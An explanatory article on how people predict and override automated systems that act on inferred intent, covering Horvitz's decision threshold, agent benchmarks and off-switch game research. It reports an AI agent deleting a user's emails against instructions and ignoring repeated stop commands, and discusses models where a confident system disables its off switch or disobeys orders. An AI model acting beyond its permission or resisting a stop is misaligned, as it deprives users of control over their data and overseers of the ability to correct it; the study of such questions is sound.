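# Predicting and overriding automated systems that act on inferred intent

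## What acting on inferred intent means for prediction and override

Many automated systems work out what a person probably wants from signals such as words, clicks, control movements or past behaviour, and act on that conclusion without an instruction for each step. This conclusion, which goes beyond what the person explicitly instructed, is called inferred intent. Acting on it saves people effort. It also affects how well they can predict what the system will do, and how easily they can stop or undo its actions when the conclusion is wrong.

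Very different systems act on inferred intent. Aircraft flight software uses control movements, selected modes and sensor readings to infer which manoeuvre or phase of flight the pilot intends. In financial markets, an execution algorithm splits a trader's large order into many small ones. It uses the order, a few settings and the state of the market to infer what pace and price the trader would accept. A recommender, which chooses or ranks items for a person, uses clicks, viewing and purchases to infer what that person will want next. An AI agent is an AI model that carries out a task over many steps using tools such as files, email or a browser. It infers the steps and limits of the task from a written request and from what it finds along the way.

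### Three requests to one email assistant

Suppose an assistant program has full access to one person's email. If she asks it to "delete message 14", it has almost nothing to infer. "Delete the newsletters" specifies the action but not which messages count as newsletters, which might include the weekly bulletin from a child's school or a shop's receipt with advertisements under it. "Tidy my inbox" also leaves open the action (delete, archive, file or unsubscribe) and when to stop. The user has some idea of what she wants, or would form one on reflection. The assistant has to infer it from the request, from how she has treated similar messages before, and from what people with full inboxes generally want.

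Acting on an explicit command differs in degree from acting on inferred intent, since even "delete message 14" leaves open whether the message goes to a bin or is permanently erased. The user can easily check the result of that command, but a user who asked for a tidy inbox may not know what to look for, because a missing message leaves no gap in the list.

Software acted on inferred intent long before AI assistants existed. *Human-Centered Aircraft Automation* (Billings, 1991) describes the MD-11, an airliner then entering service, whose software tried to infer the pilots' intentions in certain phases of flight and adjusted aircraft and engine settings to match the recommended procedures.

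### Predicting the next action and predicting the result

Predictability is how well a user can say in advance what the system will do, measured by the share of predictions that come true. It can differ from perceived predictability, which is how predictable the system feels. A user may want to predict the system's next action or its final result, and may be able to predict one but not the other.

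A passenger in a self-driving car can often predict the result of a trip without predicting the car's actions. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) uses the example of a trip into the mountains in rain and fog, where the passengers leave the route and driving style to the car and want to know only whether it will get them there safely. They may have good grounds to expect to arrive, because the car chooses each turn to reach the destination and will take a different route there if a road is closed. This prediction depends on the system being able to reach the goal and having the right one. The goal is hardly in doubt when the passengers have typed in a destination, but an assistant told to "tidy my inbox" could have the wrong idea of tidiness, and a more capable assistant may carry out that wrong idea more thoroughly.

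A user can also predict what an assistant will do without being able to predict the result she cares about. Suppose she tells it to archive all messages older than thirty days every midnight. She can predict each action exactly, but not whether she will miss a deadline in a letter from her landlord that she never answered, which was archived last night when it turned thirty-one days old.

A good success rate doesn't make a system predictable. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* describes six hypothetical self-driving systems with the same average performance, 62.5 per cent. In one, failures depend on how winding the road is, and in another on how foggy it is, so someone who knows the pattern can decide when to drive herself. Two others fail in no simple pattern, if there is any pattern at all, which makes them much harder to use safely.

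People who misjudge what an automated system is about to do sometimes intervene and prevent it. Billings describes an altitude-capture function in some high-performance aircraft, which levels the aircraft off at a height the pilot has selected. The aircraft approached that height so fast that pilots doubted the function would stop the climb. It was working properly, but some pilots disabled it by trying to slow the climb themselves.

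### Four kinds of override

An override is any user action that prevents, stops, reverses or corrects what the system does. The email user can prevent a deletion by setting a rule or refusing permission, stop one under way, or restore the messages afterwards. She can also correct the standing inference, which is the stored conclusion ("mail from this school is clutter") that led to the deletion and will lead to more.

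Under *Article 14* of the EU's AI Act, in the European Commission's consolidated text, providers of high-risk systems must enable the people who oversee them, as appropriate and proportionate, to decide against using the system, to disregard, override or reverse its output, and to halt it in a safe state with a stop button or similar means. The list does not include correcting an inference that the system keeps acting on. This omission matters much more for a system that acts for the same person every day than for one that gives a single verdict on a single case. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) comes closer to covering this, because it counts adjusting a system's parameters as a form of oversight, alongside intervening during execution and reversing faulty decisions.

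What the user needs varies with the kind of override.

| Override | Knowledge | Time | Access | Authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prevent | What the system is about to do | Before the action starts | A setting or a request for approval | The right to forbid the action |
| Stop | That the system is acting, and how to halt it | Before the task finishes | A control that works while the system is busy | The right to halt the task, even if others depend on it |
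| Reverse | What changed, and what was there before | Until the change becomes permanent | A copy or record of the earlier state | The right to alter everything the system touched |
| Correct | What the system has inferred | Before the inference leads to another action | A place to see and edit the inference | A correction that outranks later signals |

Access to an automated system is easy to overlook until someone needs to stop it. In February 2026 Summer Yue, Meta's director of AI alignment, asked an AI agent called OpenClaw to suggest what it would archive or delete from her inbox, and to take no action until she told it to. It began deleting emails anyway. In the messages that Willison (2026) reproduced, Yue asked at 6:00 pm what was going on and told the agent to stop three times over the next three minutes, but it went on running commands, one of them under the heading "Nuclear option".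 She could not stop it from her phone, so she ran to the Mac mini on which it was running. According to her message quoted in IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'*, the agent did not stop until she had killed all the processes on the machine. The OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026) reports that the agent deleted hundreds of emails.

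Yue could read the commands as they ran, so she knew enough to act, and nobody disputes that she had the right to stop them. But she had no control that worked from where she was, and the deletions continued while she went to find one. Sterz and colleagues use the word "pseudo-options" for means of intervention that only seem to influence a system, such as a malfunctioning stop button. A chat window where typing "stop" has no effect is also a pseudo-option.

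In their own account, an overseer needs causal power over the system or its effects, sufficient knowledge of the situation, self-control, and fitting intentions. Self-control includes the ability to stay focused on the task. A perfect stop button does not help much if watching a fleet of autonomous vehicles is so dull that a normal person's mind wanders.

### Where prediction and override conflict, and where each needs the other

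Suppose the assistant will not delete anything less than thirty days old, even if the user tells it to. She can be certain that it will not delete a recent message, but she also cannot use it to delete the confidential file that a colleague sent her by mistake this morning. This is a hard limit, which the system enforces whatever the user does through the normal controls. A soft limit is one that she can deliberately pass. For example, the assistant might warn her and delete the message once she confirms. She can then delete the file, but predicting what will be in the mailbox tomorrow now requires predicting her behavior too, including what she will confirm when she is tired or in a hurry. Aircraft designers have argued over the same choice for envelope protection, the flight-control software that keeps an aircraft within set limits of angle, speed and load.

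Correcting a standing inference can also make the assistant harder to predict. Billings calls adaptability and predictability "in a sense, opposites", because highly adaptive behaviour is hard to predict. Every correction changes what the assistant will do next, and not always in the way the user meant. For example, a user restores one shop's newsletter because she wants a discount code, and the following week the assistant keeps advertising emails from every shop.

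Usually, though, prediction makes override possible by giving the operator time to act. *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents* (Woods and Sarter, 1998) draws on simulator studies, surveys and incident reports to describe automation surprises, in which automation does something its operator did not expect or fails to do something the operator did expect. Crews generally realised they had misjudged the automation from the aircraft's behaviour rather than from the displays, when it flew past the point where it should have begun its descent or through the altitude where it should have levelled off. By then there might be too little time to recover, and in some accidents the misunderstanding lasted too long. The danger was greatest when the automation acted without an immediately preceding instruction, the crew's understanding of it had gaps, and feedback about its present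 and future behaviour was weak. Acting on inferred intent more or less means acting without an immediately preceding instruction, so designers of such systems start with the first condition and have to work on the other two.

Billings adds that an operator can spot a malfunction quickly only if the system normally behaves predictably, since the operator recognises the malfunction by comparing it with a picture of normal behaviour. Yue's picture came from a small test inbox, where the same instruction had worked well. It was accurate for that inbox, but her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, a step in which the agent's software condenses a long history to make room for more. By her account, the agent lost her original instruction in the process.

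Override can also make up for poor prediction. A user who can reliably undo the assistant's actions can let it try something and see what happens, which would be unwise if its deletions were permanent.

### The Shneiderman and Maes debate

In 1997 Ben Shneiderman of the University of Maryland and Pattie Maes of the MIT Media Laboratory publicly debated how much control people should hand to software that acts on their presumed wishes. They met at a conference on intelligent interfaces in January and again in March at CHI, a conference on human-computer interaction. Their exchange appeared as Shneiderman and Maes (1997), *Direct Manipulation vs Interface Agents*.

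Shneiderman advocated direct manipulation, his 1982 term for interfaces in which users point at visible objects, see the effect of each action within about a tenth of a second, and can reverse it. His central argument was that people who can see the possibilities and make each change themselves know what their actions will do, and so can take responsibility for the outcome. In *Direct Manipulation for Comprehensible, Predictable and Controllable User Interfaces*, he was also sceptical "that user intentions are so easily determined". When an adaptive system surprises a user, he wrote, she has to pause to see what happened, and may be unable to predict the next change or restore the previous state. He accepted that consulting her before each change would help, but said it could still disrupt her work.

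He also gave an example of something he thought an agent would miss. When his group plotted the records of 4,700 young offenders on one screen, odd yellow lines appeared that looked like a bug in the program. They turned out to be drug arrests made on one day in one county. He said it would be hard to program an agent to anticipate everything the eye picks up.

Maes argued that computer users had too much to manage by themselves. Twenty years earlier, everything on a computer was where its one user had put it. By 1997, users faced a vast, unstructured network that changed constantly, and many of them could not program a video recorder. Because overloaded people delegate, she expected users to delegate to software that learned their interests and took the initiative. She thought better controls would not remove this need, just as a perfect interface for fixing her car's engine would not make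 her fix it herself.

Maes argued that delegation means giving up some control, rather than all of it as critics charged. A car owner tells the mechanic what to fix and leaves the method to him. Kasbah, one of her group's agents, sold second-hand goods on the same principle. The user might set an asking price of $12 for a CD, a minimum of $9 and a deadline of two months, and the agent negotiated within those limits. The seller could not predict each offer but knew the limits of any sale. Maes insisted that users must understand what an agent does, must never feel out of control, and must be able to bypass it.

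Maes and Shneiderman both gave some ground. In her written statement for the CHI panel (Maes, Shneiderman and Miller, 1997, *Intelligent Software Agents vs. User-Controlled Direct Manipulation*), Maes held that direct manipulation would "have to give way to some form of delegation", but on stage she called the two complementary. Shneiderman conceded what he called half a point, that adaptive algorithms may be useful below the surface so long as they do not interfere with the user's prediction of behaviour. His example was a car engine that adjusts itself to temperature and fuel mixture while the driver just steps on the gas. In effect, he accepted unpredictable actions in exchange for a predictable result. That works for an engine but helps less with a request like "tidy my inbox", where the adaptive part decides what the result will be.

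Shneiderman and Maes disagreed more about responsibility. Shneiderman complained that talk of intelligent, autonomous agents encourages people to blame the computer, and that designers of agents gave too little thought to supervision. Maes answered that people should take responsibility for their agents, and that she saw no problem here specific to agents rather than software in general. Her answer probably leaves out too much. Sterz and colleagues argue that moral responsibility requires causal power, knowledge and self-control. On their account, a person can be responsible for her agent only as far as she understands it and can affect what it does. Maes wanted users to have both abilities, but a user who lacks them does not gain them by accepting the blame.

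Someone in the audience asked about cockpits and medical systems. Maes said that she had chosen to work on problems where an error does little harm, such as a wrong web page, because making agents that always do the right thing would be very hard. Shneiderman said that operators who are unsure what an automatic system will do in an emergency are likely to switch it off, even when it could have helped. Neither answer offered much help with an assistant that is usually right but can delete its user's mail. Two years later, *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999) started from this debate and proposed combining automated services with direct manipulation in a single interface, using Lookout, a system for scheduling meetings, as the worked example.

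## Deciding whether the system should act, ask or wait

In *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft Research proposed that a system should act on a guess about what its user wants only when acting has a higher expected value for the user than doing nothing. A designer who can estimate how likely the user is to want the action, and how bad each kind of mistake would be, can use this rule to set a threshold that the probability must exceed before the system acts. Researchers working on AI agents in 2026 still weigh the same quantities.

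### The threshold for acting

There are four possible outcomes, since the user may or may not want the action and the system may or may not take it. Horvitz gave each outcome a value between zero and one, but it is easier to count only the losses. If the user wants a message deleted and the system leaves it, she loses the benefit of the help, a loss of Cm (for missed help). If the system deletes a message she wanted to keep, the loss is Cw (for unwanted action). The other two outcomes involve no loss.

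| | She wants it | She does not want it |
|---|---|---|
| System acts | 0 | Cw |
| System does not act | Cm | 0 |

In Horvitz's terms, each cost is the gap between the two values in one column. Let p be the probability that she wants the action, given the evidence. Acting goes wrong with probability 1 − p, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × Cw. The expected cost of waiting is p × Cm. Acting is therefore better when (1 − p) × Cw is less than p × Cm, which rearranges to

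p > Cw / (Cw + Cm)

The right-hand side is the threshold probability, which depends only on the ratio of the two costs. If the costs are equal, the system should act whenever the user is more likely to want the action than not.

A better override justifies acting on weaker evidence. Suppose an email assistant does 99 units of harm by deleting a message the user wanted, and 1 unit by leaving a piece of clutter. It should then delete a message only if the probability that the user doesn't want it is above 0.99. If the designer adds an undo function that reduces the harm of an unwanted deletion to 3 units, this threshold falls to 0.75.

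But the undo helps only if she notices the deletion. If she notices half of the unwanted deletions in time, their average harm is 51, halfway between 3 and 99, and the threshold rises again to 0.98.

### Adding a question

The system can also ask the user. Horvitz pointed out that asking is typically better than carrying out an unwanted action but worse than carrying out a wanted one. For simplicity, suppose that a question lowers utility by 0.1 whatever the reply, and that the reply establishes whether the user wants the action. Asking is then better than waiting when p is above 0.10, and better than acting when (1 − p) × Cw is more than 0.1. The assistant should therefore ask when p is between 0.10 and 0.999 without undo, or between 0.10 and 0.967 with undo.

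If there are 1,000 messages, each of which she wants deleted with probability 0.98, deleting them all would remove about 20 that she wanted to keep. The expected loss would be 1,980 without undo and 60 with it, compared with 980 for leaving them all and 100 for asking about each one. So the assistant should ask if it has no undo and delete if it has one. But nobody would answer 1,000 questions carefully, so the loss of 0.1 per question cannot hold for all of them.

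Asking is never worthwhile if a question burdens the user more than its answer could help. An answer helps most at the threshold probability, where acting and waiting are equally bad. There it reduces the expected loss by 0.99 without undo and by 0.75 with it. If the user is so tired of questions that each one adds a loss of 0.8, an assistant with undo should stop asking altogether.

### LookOut

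Horvitz applied the rule in LookOut, an assistant for Microsoft's email and calendar program Outlook. When the user opened a message, a text classifier estimated the probability that she would want to schedule something or look at her calendar. Depending on the estimate, LookOut did nothing, asked whether she wanted help, or opened the calendar and filled in an appointment for her to edit and save. LookOut came with default values for how good or bad each outcome was, which users could change. They could also directly set the probability thresholds for asking and acting, but doing so still implies a judgment about how bad each kind of mistake is. If the only options are to act or wait, setting a threshold of 0.9 means treating an unwanted action as nine times as bad as missed help.

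The right threshold also changes with the situation. Horvitz noted that an unwanted window does more harm when the user is concentrating on other work, and less on a large screen where it covers nothing she is reading. If she is in a hurry, missed help does more harm, so the threshold falls.

LookOut also had to time its offers. Horvitz recorded how long several users looked at a message before opening the scheduling service themselves, and found that the delay rose with the length of the message along an S-shaped curve. LookOut therefore waited longer before making an offer when the message was longer. It could also learn one user's timing from her behavior, or wait for a fixed time that she chose.

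LookOut did less when it was uncertain. If it could not determine the day and hour of a meeting, it opened the calendar at the most relevant week and left the rest to the user. Its questions disappeared after a while if the user ignored them, but they stayed longer if she probably wanted the help.

One setting made LookOut easier to predict. The user could stop it from acting by itself and have it show a red check mark whenever it would have acted. Moving the cursor over the icon displayed a summary of the intended action. This let her learn when the system would act, and how, before she allowed it to act by itself. She needed a preview like this because, even if she had set both thresholds herself, she didn't know what probability the classifier would give to the next message.

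LookOut's mistakes did little harm. An unwanted offer distracted the user for a moment, and she could get help with one click if LookOut failed to offer it. LookOut was therefore an easy test of the rule, and Horvitz didn't report comparing how people scheduled with and without LookOut. The rule's assumptions matter much more for an assistant that deletes mail or spends money.

### Whether the probability can be trusted

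The rule needs calibrated probabilities, meaning that users should want about nine in ten of the actions to which the system assigns a probability of 0.9. Poor calibration does the most damage when the system assigns a probability near 1. Suppose the assistant assigns more than 0.999 to a group of deletions, but the user wants only 95 per cent of them. If deletions can't be undone, it deletes them without asking at an expected loss of 4.95 each, compared with 0.1 for asking a question. A designer would also struggle to catch the error in advance. Even a check of 1,000 deletions should find only about one mistake if 0.999 is right, which is hardly enough to distinguish 0.999 from 0.997.

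Probabilities that are accurate on the training data can also be wrong for a particular user. Horvitz first trained LookOut on about 500 messages that called for the calendar and 500 that did not. In a real inbox, perhaps one message in ten calls for it. If the scores aren't corrected for this difference, a message that scores 0.9 has only about a 0.5 probability of calling for the calendar. LookOut kept learning from each user's mail, which should have reduced the problem over time.

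Modern AI models know far more than earlier systems about what people generally want, but they still miss a lot that users leave unsaid. In *Implicit Intelligence*, Sirdeshmukh and Wetter (2026) tested 16 models on 205 scenarios set on a simulated iPhone. In one, the user wants to connect a colleague's AirPods so that the two can listen to a podcast with one earbud each. The agent passes only if it also switches the sound to mono and centres the balance, so that both hear everything properly. The best model, GPT-5.2 Pro, met every requirement in 48.3 per cent of the scenarios. A common fault was acting without first checking for relevant information, such as a calendar clash.

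In a later table of 30 entries on the same test, Labelbox's *Implicit intelligence* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 came first with 53.2 per cent. Its successor, Opus 4.7, scored only 45.9 per cent, but each score has a margin of error of almost seven points, so the drop may be chance. One scenario closely resembles the email example. A user asks the agent to delete old interview recordings to free storage. Four are past the 90-day retention limit, but two of those belong to unfinished tasks in her reminders. GPT-5.2 Pro and Opus 4.6 went by date and deleted all four. Gemini 3 Flash, which passed only 30.2 per cent of the scenarios overall, checked the reminders and deleted only the other two.

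These percentages don't measure how often agents fail in everyday use, because Sirdeshmukh and Wetter kept a scenario only if at least one leading model failed it and at least one passed, and the agents had no way to ask the user anything. The models in the table are also no longer the strongest, and some newer ones did well on a different kind of test. In *EnigmaForge*, Eisner (2026) gave 25 models bundles of letters, receipts and logbook entries that concealed a logic puzzle, without telling them what the problem was. Scores ranged from 4 to 80 out of 100, with GPT-6 Astra scoring highest. Unlike a request to tidy an inbox, though, each puzzle had one provable answer.

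Agents seem to handle unstated limits worse than unstated goals, at least in that they carry on with the task anyway. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) took 48 computer tasks and removed the goal, the background information or the constraints, or made them vague. It ran five models in four harnesses (the software that gives a model its tools and manages its work), for 20,160 runs in all. When the instructions left out the constraints, agents finished 77.5 per cent of the tasks, about as many as with full instructions. But they kept to the constraints in only 4.7 per cent of runs, compared with 98.7 per cent with full instructions, and no run both finished the task and kept to the constraints.

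That result partly reflects the test's design, since Huang and colleagues graded agents on restrictions that nobody had told them about, and a careful person might have missed some of these too. It still exposes a gap in Horvitz's rule, which compares actions for a wish that the system has already considered. If the system has never considered that a file might be off limits, it has no probability to compare with a threshold.

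### Whose costs count

The drawbacks of acting, asking or waiting differ between people as well as between situations. *Towards Informed Autonomy Design* (Zepf, Stampf and colleagues, November 2026) reports a survey of 126 drivers, most of them in Germany, about how much an in-car assistant should do by itself. For each of 14 functions, drivers chose one or more levels from 0 to 4. At level 0 the driver does everything, and at level 1 the car makes suggestions. At level 2 it acts once the driver approves, at level 3 it acts unless the driver vetoes, and at level 4 it simply acts.

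Only two functions, giving a weather update (2.77) and adjusting the ambient lighting (2.48), averaged above 2. Choosing a parking space averaged 1.71, sending a text message 1.15, starting to drive 1.07 and starting a film 0.53. About a quarter of all choices were for levels 3 and 4, at which the car does not need approval first.

Much of this fits the rule. Drivers wanted less autonomy where they saw a risk to safety, to privacy or of social embarrassment, all of which make an unwanted action more harmful. They wanted more where the function might make the journey safer, because failing to help would then do more harm. Music fits less well. A wrong song does almost no harm, yet drivers wanted less autonomy for changing the song (1.11) than for overtaking the vehicle ahead (1.48). Perhaps they doubted that the car could guess their taste. Or they may like choosing, in which case a designer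 would have to count taking the choice away as a harm in itself.

Differences between functions accounted for only 20 per cent of the variation in preferences, and general differences between drivers accounted for another 20 per cent. The remaining 60 per cent came from individual drivers' feelings about particular functions, and from noise. A single default for each function would therefore suit many people badly, which supports Horvitz's decision to let users set their own thresholds. However, the survey described no particular situation, and someone who normally wants to place her own calls may feel differently when she is late for a meeting.

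Stakes can also change between decisions within a task. In *Value of Information*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) criticised fixed confidence thresholds because designers have to tune them for each task. Their agents instead compared the expected gain from each question with the effort the user would need to answer it. In tests that included medical diagnosis and flight booking, this method matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternatives.

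### Questions that stop being cheap

Asking the user may not settle the matter, because her answer can be wrong. *CAPTURE* (2026), a paper on assistants that remember their users' preferences, includes such errors in its model. In the email example, suppose that one answer in a hundred is wrong because the user misread the question or clicked too fast, and that the assistant is evenly split on whether she wants a message deleted. Without undo, the expected loss from asking rises from 0.1 to 0.6, so the assistant should leave the message alone, which has an expected loss of 0.5. With undo, the expected loss from asking is only 0.12, and asking remains the best choice. Undo therefore limits the harm from the user's wrong answers as well as from the assistant's wrong guesses.

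Asking also assumes that the user knows better than the system. According to *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026), a system should hand over a decision when its own expected loss exceeds the other decision-maker's expected loss plus whatever is lost by asking. These may not be the decisions it is most uncertain about. A user who does not know what a system file does cannot help much in deciding whether to delete it. A question is also most useful before the agent has committed to a course of action, and less useful once side effects have built up.

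When several agents have questions for the same person, they compete for her attention. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) describes two coding agents that stop at the same moment, one to ask which time zone defines a business day and the other to ask whether a customer can combine a coupon with a loyalty discount. The paper's mathematical model has separate penalties for interrupting the person, for the time she spends answering and for the delay to each task. An agent can also search old records for the answer and withdraw its question if it finds it.

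In this model, an agent with other work to do may do better to ask early, because it can carry on until the answer arrives. One agent's question also delays the others, so no policy that looks at each task separately is optimal. When an agent should ask therefore does not depend only on its own uncertainty. In 864 simulated cases, a policy that accounted for how pairs of tasks delay each other cut costs by 18 to 31 per cent on average compared with three standard rules. Wang and colleagues assume that every answer is correct, so the saving may be smaller with a person who answers carelessly under pressure.

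The simple rule undervalues waiting. In the table of four outcomes, a system that does not act has missed its chance to help. *Proactive Service Agents* (Tang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) treats the choice as recurring, so a silent system can keep observing and may have better evidence a minute later. LookOut's delays already made some use of this. Repeated decisions also matter for mistakes, because some harm keeps growing until somebody stops the system.

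Current agents are not very good at asking for clarification. *AgentAbstain* (2026) reviews earlier tests in which models asked too few questions, especially late in long conversations, and made up missing details when using tools. The newest models vary widely. In *NFTBench* (2026), a test of agents that handle digital ownership tokens, Claude Opus 5.5 and DeepSeek-V4.1 Flash both completed 194 of 213 tasks, but Opus succeeded on 11 of the 13 that called for clarification and DeepSeek on 6. Thirteen tasks are too few for a precise comparison, but the identical overall scores did not reflect this difference.

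Asking more often does not solve the problem by itself. In *EComAgentBench* (2026), a test of shopping agents, average accuracy fell from 51.8 per cent when the customer left at most one requirement implicit to 27.2 per cent when she left three or more. An early question can only address gaps that are visible at the start. GPT-5.4 asked the customer a question in every task, almost immediately. Models that asked early usually finished the task, but they satisfied hidden requirements no more often than models that searched first and seldom asked.

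Huang and colleagues estimated how success rates would have changed if every agent that asked for missing information had received it in full. Success would have risen from 12.5 to 36.6 per cent when the goal was missing, but only from zero to 3.2 per cent when the constraints were missing, mostly because few agents asked in that case. How often agents asked depended more on the harness than on the model. With incomplete instructions, agents in the NullClaw harness asked in 26.6 per cent of runs, compared with 8.5 to 10.7 per cent in the other three harnesses.

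### Measuring whether agents do what people mean

A good test would have to count unwanted actions, missed help and needless questions together. In *Why AI Needs a “Genie Coefficient”* (IEEE Spectrum, July 2026), the security technologist Bruce Schneier and Barath Raghavan propose a test that would measure the gap between what a user asked for and what the system did, judged by what a reasonable person would have taken the request to mean. It would cover agents that misread the request, like one that is asked for coffee and buys a plantation, and agents that get the right result by unacceptable means, such as hacking an airline to book a seat.

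Schneier and Raghavan would weight each failure by the harm it would cause, which amounts to giving different actions different values of Cw. They would also account for stalling, refusals and excessive questions, because otherwise an agent could get a perfect score without doing any work. Their proposal has no scores yet, and people would have to judge what is reasonable. Developers recognise the problem. *Measuring the Tendency of AI Agents to Go Rogue* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a warning from the Chinese company Moonshot that its latest model may show "excessive proactiveness" and make unexpected decisions for users.

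*The Genie Problem* (2026), a reply in the newsletter EHO Musings, objects that such a test starts in the wrong place. It favours measuring whether an agent seeks approval before taking a consequential step that nobody has authorised, and limiting what the agent can do in the first place. It concedes that telling harmless decisions from consequential ones is the hard part. This is much the same problem as estimating Cw, but a designer can settle some of it in advance, for example by always treating payments and permanent deletions as consequential.

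The objection is right that Horvitz's rule doesn't distinguish a high probability that the user would agree from her actual agreement. Tang and colleagues' system estimates what she wants but keeps a separate record of what she has authorised, which only a verified grant, change or withdrawal of permission can alter. Under this scheme, even if an assistant estimates a 99.9 per cent chance that she would approve a payment, it still has to ask unless she has already authorised it.

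## Deciding whether the user's override should prevail

An assistant may estimate a 99.9 per cent chance that its user would approve a payment, then ask her and be told no. If it treats her answer as one more piece of evidence, it may calculate that she probably pressed the wrong button, and pay anyway. If it treats her answer as final, it will sometimes follow one she gave by mistake. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models this choice as a small mathematical game, and many later papers change the game's assumptions.

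### The off-switch game

In the game, a robot (standing for any automated system) is considering a single action and aims to do what is best for one person. She knows how good or bad the action would be for her, but the robot knows only how likely each possibility is. The robot can disable its off switch and act at once, switch itself off, which is worth 0, or propose the action and wait for her to allow it or switch the robot off.

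Suppose the action is worth +10 to her with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4.

| | Action is good (0.6) | Action is bad (0.4) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act | +10 | −10 | 2 |
| Switch off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wait, and she judges correctly | +10 | 0 | 6 |

If she judges correctly, waiting is never worse than the other two options. Compared with acting, it removes the bad outcomes and keeps the good ones, a gain of 0.4 × 10 = 4. Compared with switching off, it adds the good outcomes, a gain of 6. The same reasoning works for any probabilities and values.

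The advantage of waiting disappears as the robot becomes certain. If the action is good with probability 0.99, acting is worth 9.8 and waiting is worth 9.9. If the action is certainly good, both are worth 10, and any chance that the person would stop it by mistake makes acting better. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that a robot certain of the action's value should wait only if the person never errs.

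The argument also depends on the user's stop carrying information about whether the robot's action is good. Lightning can switch a robot off too, but it is as likely to strike during a good action as a bad one, so the robot has no reason to leave itself exposed to it. A system that treats the user's stop as a similarly random interruption has no reason to keep the switch working.

A designer can't solve the problem by making the system as unsure as possible. In the game's simulations, the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence. Extra uncertainty made it more willing to wait but less useful, and the loss was greater when the robot had more actions to choose from.

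### How often the user can be wrong

Now suppose the person errs with probability e, whether the action is good or bad. Waiting is then worth 0.6 × (1 − e) × 10 − 0.4 × e × 10 = 6 − 10e. Waiting beats acting, which is worth 2, only if e is below 0.4.

When the possible gain and loss are equal, as here, the robot should wait if the user's chance of error is lower than its own chance of being wrong about the action. A robot that is more likely to be right therefore has less reason to wait. If it is 99 per cent sure, it should wait only if she errs less than 1 per cent of the time. A larger possible loss gives the robot more reason to wait. If the possible loss were 100 instead of 10, with the same possible gain, a robot that is 99 per cent sure should still wait for a user who errs up to 9 per cent of the time.

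In *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017) let the person's error rate differ between good and bad actions. The difference matters because people who approve things all day tend to err in one direction. In the example, if the person approves everything, waiting is worth 2, the same as acting, so her supervision adds nothing. If she approves every bad action and also stops one good action in ten, waiting is worth only 1.4, and the robot would do better by acting without her.

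Sometimes the person's error rate is obviously too high for their override to prevail. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say that a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool should not offer the child a big red off switch. Wängberg and colleagues mention stock trading in milliseconds, where no human can process the data in time.

When a system is confident, even a careful adult's answers may not be reliable enough to justify deferring to them. *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) gives the example of an assistant, Rob, that can book an expensive hotel for Alice. Rob estimates that the booking is worth between −10 and +90 to her, with every value equally likely. On average, booking at once is worth 40, and asking first is worth 40.5 if she always answers correctly. If more than about 1.2 per cent of her answers are the opposite of what she really wants, Rob does better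 to book without asking.

The 1.2 per cent figure assumes that Alice is as likely to err about a terrible hotel as about a mediocre one. People probably make more mistakes when the options are close in value, and those mistakes do much less harm. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) models someone who can't reliably tell apart two options of similar value, such as risottos with slightly different amounts of butter. If 2 per cent of Alice's answers are wrong regardless of the hotel's value, asking is worth about 39.7. If the same 2 per cent arise because she answers at random when the hotel is worth between −2 and +2, asking is worth 40.48, and Rob should ask. So a designer needs to know more than the overall error rate to decide whether the system should yield.

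Neth also distinguishes listening from yielding, since a system can have good reason to collect its user's opinion but none to act on it. With an error rate of 2 per cent in his example, Rob would book regardless of what Alice said, so asking her and then ignoring the answer is worth 40, the same as not asking. Neth's more serious objection is that the game was meant to spare designers from specifying people's preferences exactly, but once users can err, whether the system yields depends on its initial probabilities, which may be just as hard to get right.

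### What a system gains by departing from orders

A system that always obeys its users carries out their mistakes. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) measures the value lost by doing so. In its model, a person gives an order in every round. The system infers her preferences from all her orders so far, then either obeys or does something else. Obedience is the probability that the system follows an order, and the autonomy advantage is the extra value it obtains compared with following the order.

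If a person's orders sometimes go against her own preferences, a system with a correct model of her can do better than one that always obeys, because it can learn from her other orders what she generally wants. If she never makes mistakes, the best system always obeys. In simulations with ten possible actions, the system obeyed less and less as it learned, until it followed only the orders that were best for her. Its advantage over a system that always obeys was eventually larger with people who made more mistakes, but it took longer to learn from them.

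A wrong model of the person's preferences can turn this gain into a loss. Milli and colleagues simulated some systems whose models left out things the person cared about. These systems disobeyed more than they should have, and could do worse than a system that always obeyed. Systems whose models included irrelevant extra features obeyed more than necessary, but still did better than one that always obeyed.

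A system whose model lacks a feature the user cares about can mistake a sensible order for an error. Suppose the email assistant uses a message's sender, age and size to estimate how much the user values it, but has no concept of a lawsuit. She tells it to keep four hundred old advertisements that her lawyer needs, all from one supplier. No preference about senders, ages or sizes fits both this order and her previous ones, so the assistant classes it as a mistake.

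Milli and colleagues proposed a test for whether a system's model of the user's preferences is missing features. The system obeys for an initial period, such as ten orders, and checks whether it can find preferences that would justify each order individually. A system with the right features nearly always can, so if it often fails, its model is probably missing something and it should go on obeying. In simulations, this check improved results when features were missing and did no lasting harm when they weren't.

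A system can also depart from an order by refusing to act. Researchers call this intelligent disobedience when the system refuses in order to prevent harm, and *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience* (2025) discusses it for assistants such as guide robots. A guide robot might refuse to lead a blind person into traffic. In *The Intelligent Disobedience Game*, Hornig (2026) shows that refusal can fail through what he calls a safety trap, in which the system keeps avoiding harm forever and the person never gets where she wants to go. She can still look for another route or guide when a system refuses, but she may have no other option when it carries on after she has told it to stop.

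### When the system's own goal is wrong

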